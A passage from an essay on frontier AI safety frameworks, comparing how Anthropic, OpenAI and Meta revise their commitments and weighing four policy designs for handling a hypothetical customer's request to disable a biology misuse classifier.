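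*Silent Revision* classes the change as a weakening, though Anthropic announced and explained it at length. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes a stronger objection, that the people who bear the risk have no way to contest a company's decisions. The new structure is also a problem because a company cannot break a recommendation it addresses to the whole industry, so outsiders can hold Anthropic only to the less demanding list.

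Anthropic replies that it will now report the gap openly. Its Risk Reports discuss whether it meets the industry recommendations, and it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its progress against them. It says it will try not to lower goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and will delay its own work until it does. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which allows lower safeguards when a rival is careless, these commitments require higher safeguards when rivals are careful. Their weakness is that Anthropic judges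 whether the conditions apply, and it admits it will often lack the information to know.

An honest plan is better than an ambitious promise that the company ignores. The critic of OpenAI's framework alleges that OpenAI ignored a promise in the original version to have its test results independently audited. But Anthropic's argument is strongest for measures that no company can achieve alone, such as stopping the best-equipped states. It does not justify loosening measures Anthropic already has in place. Anthropic seems to accept this for known biological and chemical weapons, where it may change the details of its protections but promises to keep them at least as robust as they are now.

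### One customer's request, under four designs

That promise leaves discretion in only one direction, and a framework can limit discretion this way by other means too. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model rated High for biology. A drug company with 40,000 staff complains that the biology classifier keeps interrupting its scientists, and asks the developer to switch it off for the whole account. The contract is worth $200 million a year and comes up for renewal in three weeks. The classifier blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and 10 per cent of harmless biology requests. A narrower version would block 96 per cent of the dangerous requests and 3 per cent of the harmless ones.

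The first design is a fixed minimum that the developer can raise but not lower. If every product must block at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests, the sales team knows in advance that it cannot offer to switch the classifier off. It can still offer the narrower version, which removes most of the interruptions. Meta's illustrative minimum for refusing biological weapons requests has the same form, but it is only 80 per cent for plain requests, which would let the developer weaken the classifier much further.

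A single minimum would also rule out trusted access for the few scientists who need help with dangerous pathogens. The developer could set a different minimum for them, as Anthropic did in its October 2024 policy. Anthropic required products on general release to pass intensive red-teaming, but required access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users.

The drug company might then propose using a smaller model, fine-tuned on its own chemistry data, and argue that a less capable model does not need the classifier. If modified models inherit the strictest rating of any model they come from, the smaller model is rated High until a full assessment shows otherwise. Meta has a similar rule for minor modifications, with safeguards "at least equivalent" to the original ones. Under that wording, the sales team could still argue that the customer's own security checks are equivalent to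 a classifier. An inheritance rule also means that someone must pay for tests to clear the small model even if it is harmless.

OpenAI applies a more lenient presumption to models derived from ones below High. This would not help the drug company, but it shows why developers need to announce changes to such rules. *Silent Revision* classes the presumption as a silent weakening because OpenAI put it in a footnote and left it out of a change log with twelve entries.

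Suppose the developer decides that 300 of the scientists need the classifier removed. A framework could require it to publish a reason for each exception, along with the type of customer, the number of users, the controls that replace the classifier and the date the exception ends. Staff would be embarrassed to publish that they made an exception to keep a customer from leaving, so they would have to find a better reason or refuse. Readers could also count the exceptions and see how they add up, which is hard to notice when each one is decided separately. The developer should leave out the customer's name, since thieves could use it to choose which accounts to steal.

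If publication is the only check on exceptions, it may come too late. Anthropic reports noteworthy departures from its described safeguards, but generally not until its next Risk Report, which could be months away. By then, other customers may have demanded the same exception.

An outside reviewer with no financial interest in either company could examine the exception before it takes effect. The reviewer would need to see why 300 scientists require it and test the replacement controls. Outside review is the strongest check on commercial pressure but also the slowest. If it takes a month, it will miss the renewal date, and there are too few qualified reviewers to examine every small request. The developer could reserve outside review for exceptions that remove a safeguard against its most severe risks. Without an agreed audit standard, two reviewers might still reach different conclusions.

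These designs work best together, because the fixed minimum and the inherited rating let the developer decide most of the request without negotiating. The developer can give all 40,000 staff the narrower classifier before the contract expires. The 300 scientists also keep it until the reviewer approves their exemption and the developer publishes its reasons.
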